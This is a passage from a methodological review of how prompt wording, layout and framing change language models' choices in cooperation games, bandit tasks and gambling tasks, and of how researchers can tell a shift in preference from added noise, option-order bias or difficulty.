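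This defence fails when a change to the prompt carries no social information. The best evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which the prompt also describes the model as a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff. Ye and colleagues wrote this description as prose, as a bulleted list and as a small table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the prose, 23% with the list and 97% with the table. The list and the table use almost the same words, so a model that understood them should have had no reason to treat them differently.

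Haiku cooperated 78 percentage points less with the list than with prose, and Gemini 36 points less, while DeepSeek changed by only about 1 point. In GPT-5.2, the layout of a few lines had about four times the effect of moral language. Layout may also have affected the moral comparison. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the prose description, which leaves no room for the 19-point increase from moral language. It must therefore have cooperated much less under the standard prompt in the moral comparison, even though that prompt used the same prose description. Either some other detail of the prompt differed between the two experiments, or the results vary a lot between batches of games.

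For most of these games, both explanations are probably partly right. Words such as "exploit", "friend" and "everyone will survive" give a model something to reason from, and people react to such words too. Bullet points add nothing to reason from, so the large effect of using a list makes it hard to conclude that GPT-5.2 or Haiku has a settled attitude to cooperation. In their May paper, Ye and colleagues similarly treat the description of the game as relevant context that a researcher should report with the result, and the layout of the player's description as irrelevant.

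Researchers sometimes use neutral labels to try to avoid this problem. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the actions are called "Blue" and "Yellow", and the prompt never names the game. This removes the moral associations of "cooperate" and "defect", but the model still has to infer what kind of situation it is in. Its choices under neutral labels may therefore be no closer to its real preferences than its choices when the prompt describes a game among friends.

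## Card decks and slot arms whose odds must be learned

When a prompt leaves out the odds, a model has to learn them by trying the options. It can do badly because it tries the best option too rarely or because it misreads the results it already has. A change in wording can affect either problem, so it is harder than in a one-off gamble to tell whether the wording changed the model's aim or the difficulty of the task.

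### Why it can pay to try an unfamiliar option

In a bandit task, the player learns about an option, or arm, only by choosing it. Suppose one arm is known to pay $1 on 60% of pulls. A second, untried arm is equally likely to pay $1 on 80% of pulls or on 20%. The first arm pays 60 cents on average and the second pays 50, so a player with one pull left should take the first.

With ten pulls left, the player can try the second arm once, stay with it after a win and go back after a loss. A win raises the chance that the arm is good to 80%, and its expected payout to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The ten pulls then earn, on average,

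0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.60) = $6.26

The first arm alone would earn $6.00. The trial costs ten cents on average and is worth it whenever at least four pulls remain. Researchers usually score players by regret, the difference between what the best arm would have earned and what the player's choices earned.

### A deck preference that survived 19 variants

*BioLLMAgent* (2026) describes the standard version of the Iowa Gambling Task, a bandit task in which the player draws 100 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their large penalties make them lose money over time, while C and D gain money. Half of the cards in A and C carry a penalty, compared with a tenth of those in B and D. With typical payoffs, each card from deck B earns $100 and one in ten also costs $1,250, so ten cards lose $250 on average. If the penalties fall at random, a player has a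 35% chance of drawing ten cards from B without a penalty.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, turned the decks into treasure chests, changed the payoffs and had five models play 80 rounds. All five did better than a group of 120 people. The two good decks, C and D, had the same long-term return, and in the last ten rounds people chose them about equally often (32% and 29%). GPT-4o chose D, where penalties were rarer, 44% of the time and C 27%.

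The researchers then ran GPT-4o on 19 variants of the task, for ten sessions each. Two variants lowered the temperature. Four changed the scores by halving them, doubling them, or adding 100 or 200 points. Two moved the task into an economic or a medical setting, and the rest gave the model a role, such as a child, an elderly person, a member of an ethnic group, or someone who seeks or avoids risk. GPT-4o favoured deck D in all 19 variants.

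This null result is informative. If GPT-4o had no real preference between the two decks, D would have about a one in 500,000 chance of coming out ahead 19 times in a row. Wording can also affect GPT-4o's choices, as its response to gain and loss wording showed.

But the check covers only the direction of the preference, so a variant could have halved its size and still passed. The original prompt also included a warning that some chests were worse than others and should be avoided, which is the main thing players are supposed to learn from the game. It also required reasons before each choice, which may have made the answers steadier.

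Li and colleagues also used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which there are no odds to learn. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. The player guesses the colour and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current points. If a fraction *p* of the boxes have the more common colour, betting a fraction *b* on that colour multiplies the player's points, on average, by

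1 + *b*(2*p* − 1)

This is above 1 even when the boxes split six to four, so a player who wants the highest expected score should always bet 95%. A more cautious player, whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the score, would bet 25% at six to four and 75% at nine to one.

People raised their bets as the odds improved. GPT-4o generally bet less than 50% whatever the odds, which matches neither how people bet nor the prompt's instruction to maximise points. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% at all odds, which is close to what that instruction calls for, so flat betting isn't a mistake in itself.

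GPT-4o's bets didn't rise with the odds in any of the 19 variants of this task either. The prompt states the number of boxes of each colour, so a failure to learn the odds can't explain this. But the test only measures whether bets rise with the odds, so it would not detect a role that raised or lowered every bet equally. The setting did affect the colour guess, which is the easiest part of the task. GPT-4o reliably guessed the more common colour except in the economic and medical versions.

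### Telling a model to explore

Early results with bandit tasks were discouraging. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, mostly in games of 100 rounds. In the hard version, one of five arms paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In the easy version, one of four paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%.

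The 32 prompts covered every combination of five two-way choices. The story was about pressing buttons or showing advertisements, and the text was either neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploring and exploiting. The prompt gave past results as a raw list or as a summary for each arm. The model replied with one arm or a probability for each, with or without written reasoning.

In a longer test of 500 rounds with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm early in more than 60% of games and never chose it again. Only GPT-4 with the hint, the summary and written reasoning explored well. It failed when given a raw list instead of the summary. The summary contains only counts and averages that the model could have worked out from the list, so the hint was apparently not enough when the model also had to calculate them. The researchers ran GPT-4 on only some of the prompts, usually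 for ten games each, because it was expensive.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested a much smaller change of wording, again on old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5). Both prompts asked the model to maximise its total reward, one "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" and the other "by finding out which arm has the highest probability of success".

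With three or five arms and randomly drawn payout rates, the second wording reduced regret, and GPT-4 did best. With the first wording, models often settled on a poor arm early. The first wording sounds as if the player already knows which arm is best, so the second may have helped by removing that misleading suggestion. In preliminary tests, encouraging "an efficient exploration approach" did not help.

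Sasso and colleagues also varied the difficulty, using two arms whose payout rates were 20, 40 or 60 percentage points apart. GPT-4 was competitive with standard algorithms when the gap was 40 or 60 points but struggled at 20. Arms with similar payout rates take many more pulls to tell apart. If the two rates are equally far above and below 50%, the gap reaches twice its standard error after about 48 pulls of each arm at 20 points, 11 at 40 and 4 at 60.

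By testing both wordings at all three gaps, researchers could check whether "finding out" raises the share of pulls that go to the best arm as much as making the task easier by widening the gap from 20 to 40 points. The results would also help show how the wording works. If it makes a model try more arms, the model should spread its first few pulls more widely at every gap. If it only helps the model interpret the results of its pulls, the benefit should be small at 60 points, where a few pulls are enough to identify the best arm, and larger at 20.

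The published experiment does not make the full comparison, because only GPT-4 with the better prompt played the games with different gaps. Regret would also be a poor measure for that comparison, since one wrong pull adds three times as much regret at a gap of 60 points as at 20.

### Misleading names and cover stories

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) varies the names of the options and the story around them. In the simplest version, three options always pay 75, 50 and 25 points, and the model has ten turns. The prompt describes an abstract three-armed bandit, a farmer choosing a field to plant, or a website recommending clothes. Option names are either random, such as "f4tjo5", or meaningful, and the meaningful names can be helpful or misleading. When the names rank the options misleadingly, for example, "Lowest Reward" pays 75 points and "Highest Reward" pays 25.

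Two additions to the prompt are meant to counter the effect of the names. One is a warning that the names may be misleading, and the other is the same warning plus the line "Make sure to explore". The table shows how many points models lost on average compared with always choosing the best option. The maximum loss is 500, and a model that tries each option once and then stays with the best loses 75.

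| Model and story | Random names | Misleading ranks | Misleading ranks, warning | Misleading ranks, warning and "explore" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, bandit | 80 | 395 | 235 | 123 |
| Qwen3-32B, farm | 78 | 358 | 180 | 120 |
| Qwen3-32B, clothing | 80 | 448 | 390 | 95 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, bandit | 145 | 395 | 315 | 85 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, farm | 238 | 455 | 215 | 95 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing | 238 | 500 | 433 | 125 |
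| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, bandit | 75 | 133 | 83 | 115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, farm | 75 | 83 | 75 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | 75 | 110 | 78 | 115 |

The misleading ranks made Qwen and OLMo lose most of the points they could lose. In the clothing story, OLMo chose the worst option on every turn of every game. Gemini lost much less, perhaps because it could reason at any length, while the other two had only 150 tokens (words or parts of words) to reason in. Each figure comes from just ten games, so the small differences mean little.

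Austin and colleagues are too strict in treating any influence of the names as a departure from rational choice. A name is information, and someone who sees an option called "Highest Reward" has good reason to try it first. When it pays 25 points, that payoff alone doesn't show that the other options pay more. A model that keeps choosing it relies too much on the name, but its choices are not contradictory.

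The warning also adds information, and it usually helped when the names were misleading. Adding the "explore" line helped Qwen and OLMo much more, though the researchers never tested that line without the warning. In the farm story with random names, the two lines together cut OLMo's loss from 238 points to 78. OLMo therefore did poorly there because it failed to try the options, a problem that misleading names worsened but didn't cause.

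Gemini already tried nearly every option, and "explore" made it lose more than the warning alone did. With helpful ranks in the abstract story, Qwen lost no points without the extra lines and 83 points with both. Following the instruction was still sensible there, because nothing in the prompt showed that the names were accurate. The effect of an instruction to explore therefore depends on how much a model already explores and how reliable the names are.

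The stories are harder to compare because, as Austin and colleagues state, they are "not independent of task difficulty". The clothing prompt also describes the user's preferences and climate. The random names provide a partial check because they make those details useless. Qwen and Gemini lost about the same amount in all three stories, so neither the story nor the extra text seems to have affected them much by itself. OLMo did better in the abstract version, where the prompt calls the task a bandit problem, which may have helped it recall textbook strategies.

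When options have realistic names, the difficulty of the task and the plausibility of the best option change together. Gemini lost only 75 points when "Arid Desert" was the best field, but 278 when a tank top was the best item for someone in a cold climate. The clothing task may be harder, or a tank top may seem less plausible than a desert field. In one game, Gemini had received 50 points for a T-shirt and 25 for a flannel shirt. It rejected the untried tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold, then went back to the flannel shirt because it suited the climate better. Rejecting the tank top relied on reasonable background knowledge, but returning to the flannel shirt gave that knowledge more weight than the points Gemini had already received.

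Making every payoff negative also affected exploration, with the names unchanged. The researchers subtracted 100 from each payoff, so the options paid −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options stayed the same, but Qwen's loss with misleading ranks in the abstract story fell from 395 points to about 85. A simple learner that expects an untried option to pay zero would behave similarly, since it would stay with an option that pays 25 and leave one that pays −75. A player who doesn't know the range of payoffs can reasonably use the sign as a clue, so this isn't a pure framing effect either.

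### Early luck and sampling settings

Some differences between prompts may have nothing to do with wording. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to search for gold on Planet X or Planet Y, allowing only one-letter replies. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in every condition. In one, both planets had gold 25% of the time.

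The models almost always began with planet X. At temperature 0, in 90% to 97% of games, they then spent at least 80% of the game on a single planet, and they rarely switched after finding nothing. Averaging across games can hide this pattern. At one setting, DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time overall, but within a game it usually chose one much more often than the other. People's choices also averaged close to even, but they varied much less from person to person than DeepSeek's did from game to game.

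This affects any comparison of two prompts. Suppose a model is equally likely to get stuck on either planet, and a researcher runs ten games with each of two identical prompts. The share of choices that go to X will differ between the prompts by chance, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. If the researcher treated the 1,000 choices per prompt as independent, they would calculate a standard error of about 2 points and could easily mistake chance for a strong effect of wording.

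The order and labels of the options can mislead too. If a new prompt also moves an option to the top of the list, a model's preference for the first option looks like an effect of the new wording. Austin and colleagues shuffled the options before each game, and Li and colleagues rotated theirs, so a fixed preference for one position can't explain their main results.

Sampling temperature can also matter. Wang and colleagues found much the same rigid pattern at most temperatures, but Gemini behaved differently at temperature 2. When one planet had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, Gemini found gold in about 74 of 100 rounds at temperature 0 and only 50 at temperature 2. It switched planets after 51% of failures, up from 1%, and this switching was mostly erratic rather than exploratory.

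The researchers attribute the drop to invalid replies, which they estimate at about 2% of all replies and counted as finding nothing. Such replies could directly eliminate only about two finds per game, so most of the drop must have another cause, such as more random choices. A study that compares prompts therefore has to keep the temperature fixed and report invalid replies separately.

### Choosing what to try and interpreting the results

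Models have improved at these tasks since 2024, partly because many now reason before they answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave several models the same prompt with the thinking step on and off. In a two-arm game with fixed average payoffs, models with thinking on deliberately chose uncertain options about as much as people do. In a four-arm game whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, they still explored less effectively than people. Since the prompt stayed the same, the improvement in the simple game must come from the extra reasoning.

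Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, studied how players choose what to try separately from how they interpret the results. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the 90% button. Only the final answer counts, so there is no reason to press a button except to learn.

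For each game, the researchers calculated how well a perfect reasoner would have done with the evidence the player collected. Any shortfall from that level comes from misinterpreting the evidence. A perfect player chooses the right button in 67.8% of games, and the gap between that result and the perfect reasoner's comes from pressing the wrong buttons while collecting evidence.

Across eight models, longer reasoning cut the loss from misinterpretation by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from choosing buttons poorly by only 3.0 points. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. The best model, GPT-5 mini, succeeded roughly 61% of the time, about as often as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which evidence to gather.

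The same method could show how a prompt helps. Telling a model to "make sure to explore" should mainly change which buttons it presses, while giving it a summary of past results should mainly reduce mistakes in its final answer. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 needed both kinds of help, but the usual score, total reward, did not separate their effects.

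## Telling a change of preference from a change in difficulty

Guiomar and colleagues could separate two kinds of mistake because their button game has a best answer for any set of evidence. A choice between a gamble and a sure amount has no such answer, since a model may reasonably prefer safety. If a new wording makes a model gamble less, it may have made gambling less attractive to the model or only made the options harder to compare. The gambling rate on one menu can't show which, but rates from two or more menus often can.

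### A shift or more noise

Economists describe unreliable choices by giving each option an internal score and letting chance disturb the comparison. If the gamble has score *u*₁ and the sure amount has score *u*₂, then

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*₁ − *u*₂)/τ))

This is the softmax formula for two options, with τ as the noise scale. As τ increases, the probability approaches 50%. Buchanan and Foster show that when a model must answer with one letter, its scores have exactly the same role as the options' values in the economists' formula.

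The formula is easier to use in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / τ

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. At 80%, the odds are four to one and the log-odds are 1.39. At 20%, the log-odds are −1.39. Equal changes in the score gap produce equal changes in log-odds, but not in probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

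Suppose a model chooses a good gamble over a sure amount 80% of the time, and a new wording cuts this to 60%. The log-odds of choosing the gamble fall from 1.39 to 0.41. If the wording made gambling less attractive, it subtracted 0.98 from the log-odds. If it made the choice noisier, it multiplied them by 0.29, as if τ were 3.4 times as large.

A second menu offers a worse gamble, which the model chose 20% of the time under the old wording, a log-odds of −1.39. A shift against gambling subtracts 0.98 from this, giving −2.37, or about 9%. Noise multiplies it by 0.29, giving −0.41, or 40%. The shift lowers the rate on both menus, while noise pulls both rates towards 50%.

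Telling the two apart takes a fair number of runs, because the predictions depend on three estimated rates. With 50 runs per prompt, the 95% range is about 3–23% for the shift prediction and 26–56% for the noise prediction. Those ranges are only about three percentage points apart, and the new rate on the second menu has its own sampling error. Many experiments in this field use 50 runs or fewer.

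Choices from a single menu are sometimes enough to show a shift in preference. Extra noise can pull a choice rate towards 50% but never past it, so a rate that crosses 50% must involve a shift. Gemma stopped playing the slot machine 64% of the time without the target instruction and 6% with it. Noise alone can't explain that drop, at least if the model decides whether to bet before it decides how much. GPT-4.1's move from 100% safe choices under gain wording to 38% under loss wording must also involve a shift. GPT-4o's move from 100% to 59% could come from either a shift or noise, because it stays above 50%.

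The two-menu test assumes that the wording lowers the gamble's score by the same amount on both menus and that the noise scale is the same on both. The first assumption is doubtful if one gamble is much riskier than the other, because a more risk-averse chooser would penalise the riskier one more. If the gamble always comes second, the test also cannot distinguish a new dislike of gambling from a stronger tendency to pick the first option.

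Random replies can also be mistaken for more noise. If a model misreads the question in two-thirds of runs and answers at random in those runs, its rates on the two menus become 60% and 40%, the same as under the noise explanation. Testing a third menu, on which the model originally gambled 99% of the time, would distinguish the two explanations. The rate there would fall to 79% with more noise and to 66% with random replies.

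Even a clear result doesn't show why the scores moved. In most experiments, the researcher fixes the temperature, so a wording can make choices more random only by shrinking the gap between the options' scores. That gap may be small because the model can't do the arithmetic or because it has only a weak preference between the options. A shift in the scores is also ambiguous, because a wording that led a model to overlook the top prize would lower the gamble's score on every menu without changing the model's attitude to risk.

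### Separate estimates for risk aversion and strength of choice

Buchanan and Foster applied this approach to hundreds of menus instead of two. They asked twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering, to choose between two investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely returns spread around the average. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

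*V* = μ − *r*(μ² + σ²)

and that the gap between the model's scores is κ times the gap in *V*. The first parameter, *r*, measures risk aversion. The second, κ, measures how strongly a difference in value moves the answer, so a low κ means noisy choices. All twelve models had a positive *r*, which makes them risk-averse on these menus.

They then reworded the prompt for the seven open-weight models, keeping the numbers the same. One version replaced the sentences with a compact list, and another used more neutral wording, such as "comparing" portfolios instead of having "options". The table shows four of the models.

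| Model | κ, original | κ, list | κ, neutral | *r*, original | *r*, list | *r*, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

The neutral wording mainly made Qwen less consistent in picking the more valuable portfolio, and it raised Qwen's risk aversion only slightly. When one portfolio was worth 5 units more than the other, Qwen picked it about 83% of the time with the original prompt and 72% with the neutral one.

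Ministral's risk aversion changed instead. With the original prompt, it would trade a portfolio with a 10% return and a 10% standard deviation for one with a 20% standard deviation only if the return rose to about 14.7%. With the list, a return of about 11.4% would be enough, a difference an investor would notice. Both parameters changed for Llama, but its κ is so low that it often chooses almost at random.

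The same harmless edits changed the strength of choice in one model and the apparent attitude to risk in another. Reporting only how often each model took the riskier portfolio would have made these look like the same kind of effect.

There is good evidence that the method can recover a preference a model really has. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow chosen values of *r*, then estimated *r* from menus outside the training set. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, their estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but each estimate is more than three of their reported standard errors from its target. The differences are still tiny in practical terms.

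The assumption that all menus share one noise scale is less well supported. When the researchers replaced their chosen menus with randomly drawn ones, *r* hardly changed for most models, but κ rose by 25–47% in six of the seven. A comparison of two wordings should therefore use the same menus for both, because an effect of the menus could otherwise be mistaken for a change in noise.

### Worse options, useless options and option order

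In the easiest test of rational choice, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and every model was more likely to choose it than the other. The models could therefore read and rank the numbers, even though none had a reasoning step and several were small.

Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. A chooser with settled preferences would ignore it, and the odds between the original two would stay the same. If *D* is the change in those log-odds, their index of stability is

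2 / (1 + e^|*D*|)

A score of 1 means no change. The scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the change were equal on every menu, a score of 0.12 would mean the useless portfolio had multiplied or divided the odds by about 15.

The ranking of models on this index is misleading, though. Gemma's κ is 38 times Llama's, so the same proportional variation produces a far larger *D* in Gemma. A model with only a weak preference between portfolios will therefore look stable. Buchanan and Foster's training experiments also suggest that the index depends on κ. They trained three copies of Llama to the same low risk aversion but with different target values of κ. The index was 0.95 at κ = 1 and 0.50 at κ = 4. By a rough calculation, the larger scale alone would have lowered it only to about 0.80, so something else changed as well.

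The order of the options also mattered. Buchanan and Foster write in the main text that models favour a position only when the two portfolios are identical, but their appendix shows otherwise for the seven open-weight models, which saw each menu in both orders. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, no model chose the same position in both orders. But the models did so in 14% of menus with a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of menus with two portfolios of about equal value.

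Those are the menus that reveal an attitude to risk, so position bias is a serious problem for anyone trying to measure one. Buchanan and Foster deal with it by showing each menu both ways and taking half the difference between the log-odds of choosing A:

corrected gap = ½ × (gap in original order − gap in swapped order)

Subtracting the result for one order from the result for the other cancels out a bonus for coming first, because that bonus has the same sign in both orders. The real preference remains because it changes sign when the portfolios swap places.

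Asking for reasoning didn't solve the problem. In four of the small models, κ rose when the prompt asked for an explanation first, which fits the idea that reasoning makes the comparison easier. Risk aversion rose in two and fell in the other two. But the effect of option position also grew in all four, by a larger factor than κ, and in Qwen3 8B it switched to favoring the other option. These are small models that wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it, so the result may not apply to current reasoning models.

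### One wording is one observation

Three wordings are still few, and *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) tested a single cue in 1,024 wordings of the same question. The current version uses four open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Glimmer. In the main example, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B costs $350 and takes two. Mohammadi read the models' scores directly, so none of the results below come from random sampling of answers.

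The cue was the word "only", as in "costs only $200". With the original wording, it raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 43.8% to 53.1%. On its own, this result would suggest that the sales phrase works on this model.

Mohammadi then prepared ten small edits that leave the offer unchanged, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. These can be combined to give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 wordings. Adding "only" raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. The average effect was −0.01 log-odds. When the prompt's single edit was replacing "costs" with "is priced at", adding "only" had no effect.

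The word "only" changed the score in three-quarters of the wordings, but the direction depended on the surrounding text, so the average change was near zero. The word therefore had no dependable effect on this model's choice between these flights. The cue made the two Gemma models less likely to choose the cheaper flight in nearly every wording. This is the opposite of what a seller would want, but its consistency makes it look much more like a property of the cue itself.

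The original effect was also small, at about 0.37 log-odds, while raising flight A's price by $150 moved the score by 3.25. The published changes for single edits are all close to multiples of 0.125, which suggests that the model's arithmetic rounds its scores to steps of that size. If so, the whole effect was three steps. Inserting four invisible characters after the question produced the same rise, from 43.8% to 53.1%. Such an edit is a good placebo because no theory of persuasion predicts that it will have an effect.

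Mohammadi uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the credit among edits that affect one another. An edit's Shapley value is the change in log-odds when it is added to the prompt, averaged over all possible orders of adding the edits one at a time.

In an example with two changes, the first raises flight A's price by $150 and the second makes all ten small edits at once. The price rise lowers the log-odds of choosing flight A by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 after the edits. The edits raise the log-odds by about 0.50 at the old price and 1.25 at the new one. Averaging each effect over the two possible orders of the changes gives −2.88 for the price rise and +0.88 for the edits, which add up to −2.00, the effect of making both changes.

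The same calculation gave "only" a Shapley value of 0.03, again close to zero. Because the Shapley value is an average, it can be near zero either when an edit has no effect or when its effects in opposite directions cancel out. Mohammadi therefore also reports each edit's effect when it is made alone and when it is added last.

The 1,024 wordings aren't independent tests, since they all combine the same ten edits to one question. In seven of the eight flight questions with unequal prices, all except the main example, the cue "only" made Muse Glimmer less likely to choose the cheaper flight, even with the original wording.

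For the rest of the field, this means that running one prompt many times measures that prompt, not the idea behind it. Suppose a researcher tests *m* wordings of an instruction with *n* runs each, and the true rates under those wordings vary with a standard deviation of *s*. The standard error of the average is then

√(*s*²/*m* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*mn*))

When *s* is 10 percentage points and *p* is near 50%, 100 runs of one wording give a standard error of about 11 points. Splitting those 100 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to about 6 points. With only one wording, the standard error stays above 10 points no matter how many runs are added.

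Some results in this field, such as a doubling of the bankruptcy rate, are large enough to hold up despite this. But Lee and colleagues used only one sentence to ask models to set a target. Testing several paraphrases, with and without the word "target", would show how much of the effect comes from the request to set a goal and how much from that particular wording.

The two-menu test would also be useful for one of Mohammadi's results. Without a described role, Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 91.5%. Adding "You are a consumer" reduced this to 56.2%, although the sentence doesn't mention money or time. It may have shifted the model's preference towards speed, or weakened its preferences generally. To find out which, we could add the same sentence to a question where the model otherwise favours a faster, more expensive flight. The probability of choosing that flight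 should rise if the preference shifted towards speed, and fall towards 50% if the model's preferences weakened.

### Taking the risk out of a gamble

Fitting curves to choices can separate a shift from noise, but it can't show whether the shift comes from an attitude to risk or from a consistent mistake in valuing gambles. Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) addresses this by having people value the same 100 boxes both as a gamble on one random box and as a riskless average of them all.

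If 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 hold nothing, the average is $22.50. A payment of that average involves no risk, so no attitude to risk can justify valuing it at $20. If people undervalue this payment and the gamble by the same amount, their caution about the gamble may be a mistake in valuing it and have little to do with disliking risk.

In both versions, people overvalued sets with few full boxes and undervalued sets with many, and the pattern reversed when the boxes held losses. Prospect theory attributes this pattern to how people treat probabilities, but the riskless version has no probabilities. Across tasks, the pattern was about 97% as strong without risk as with it, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors in one version also tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62.

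Oprea suggests that people use a rough guess to avoid the effort of setting the problem up and thinking it through. Difficult sums don't seem to be the main reason, because the results hardly changed when Oprea ran another version with 4 boxes instead of 100 and, in some tasks, $20 instead of $25. A prompt that only makes the numbers rounder may therefore not remove the difficulty.

The main criticism is that many participants didn't understand the experiment. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, 75% of them made at least one error on the comprehension questions. About 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10 full boxes above 90, compared with roughly 3% in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no errors on the comprehension questions, the median person valued the riskless version correctly and still valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

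Careless answers can also produce the disputed pattern without any shared way of thinking. Someone who picks random values between $0 and $25 will average $12.50, which is too high for a payment worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50, with or without risk. The same person will make large errors in both versions, which contributes to the correlation.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the criticism depends on using medians. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of the riskless version still differed from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation remained. Oprea also points out that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that people made fewer errors as they went through them.

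This reply weakens the claim that the effect disappears among people who understood, but it doesn't fully answer the point about careless answers, which distort means more than medians. Data Colada also reports an experiment by George Wu, one of the critics, that used simple choices between two options, where random answers pull the results towards 50% and can't produce the usual pattern. People treated the risky and riskless versions quite differently. Difficulty seems to explain some of what looks like an attitude to risk in people, but Oprea's experiment probably overstates how much.

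Horton and colleagues have extended Oprea's study to language models. The design, which pairs a gamble with a riskless version, could also show whether rewording a prompt affects gambles in particular. The wording experiments in the earlier sections don't include a riskless version, but a small change to the token gamble would create one. The prompt could describe 100 boxes, 50 holding 20 tokens each and 50 empty, and the model would receive the average, which is 10 tokens.

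GPT-4.1 valued the ordinary gamble at about 7.6 tokens. If it also valued the riskless version at 7.6, its caution would be a mistake, not risk aversion. To test a new wording, a researcher would measure both values before and after the change. If both fall by the same amount, the new wording has made the problem harder. If only the gamble's value falls, the wording has changed how the model treats risk. Asking the model to choose between two options would be better than asking it for a price, for the reason Wu's experiment illustrates.

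A weakness of this comparison is that only the riskless prompt tells the model to take an average. Some errors could therefore disappear from the riskless version for reasons unrelated to risk. Stating the expected value in both prompts would reduce this problem. If the model were still cautious only in the gamble, that would be better evidence of a preference.

### Choosing a control

Most of the controls in the earlier experiments rule out only one explanation each. Stating the odds tests whether the model lacked information, and stating the rational answer tests whether it failed to work that answer out. Varying the gap between two slot arms changes the difficulty directly. Ge and colleagues fitted a parameter β, which is the inverse of τ. For losses, β was so low in two Qwen models that their choices were nearly random, so their apparent change of attitude between gains and losses may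 be mostly noise.

A result of "no effect" needs as much checking as a positive one. Chandramouli and Gernand fixed a 10-point threshold in advance, which stopped them from treating an imprecise estimate as evidence of no difference. A model may also give one answer such a high probability that an effect of wording doesn't show in its choice. Gemma 4 31B gave the cheaper flight a probability below one in a thousand however many blank lines Mohammadi inserted, so its choice looked stable. But its score varied by 5.19 log-odds, more than any other model's. On a question where two options were about equally likely, a change that size would move the probability of choosing one of them from about 7% to 93%.

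The table lists the main alternatives to a change of preference, with a control for each.

| Rival explanation | Control that tests it | Case that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear aim | Compare prompts with and without a stated goal | Mikaelson and colleagues added a goal line to scenarios such as the drought |
| Missing information | Give the odds and payouts in every version | Lee and colleagues listed both in every investment prompt |
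| Hard arithmetic or valuation | State the rational answer, or remove the risk and keep the rest | Lee and colleagues told models that stopping was best; Oprea used riskless boxes with people |
| Noise | Repeat identical prompts, and estimate the shift and the noise scale from several menus | Zhang and colleagues compared reworded advice questions with exact repeats; Buchanan and Foster estimated both parameters |
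| Option order | Show every menu in both orders | Buchanan and Foster swapped the two portfolios |
| Parsing errors | Count unusable replies separately, and repeat the analysis on complete replies | Lee and colleagues checked their result on Claude and Gemini |
| No room for an effect | Use menus where the model is undecided, or read its scores | Mohammadi read the scores; Imperatrice and colleagues read Jev's probabilities |
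| A lucky wording | Repeat the change in many equivalent prompts | Mohammadi tested "only" in 1,024 wordings |
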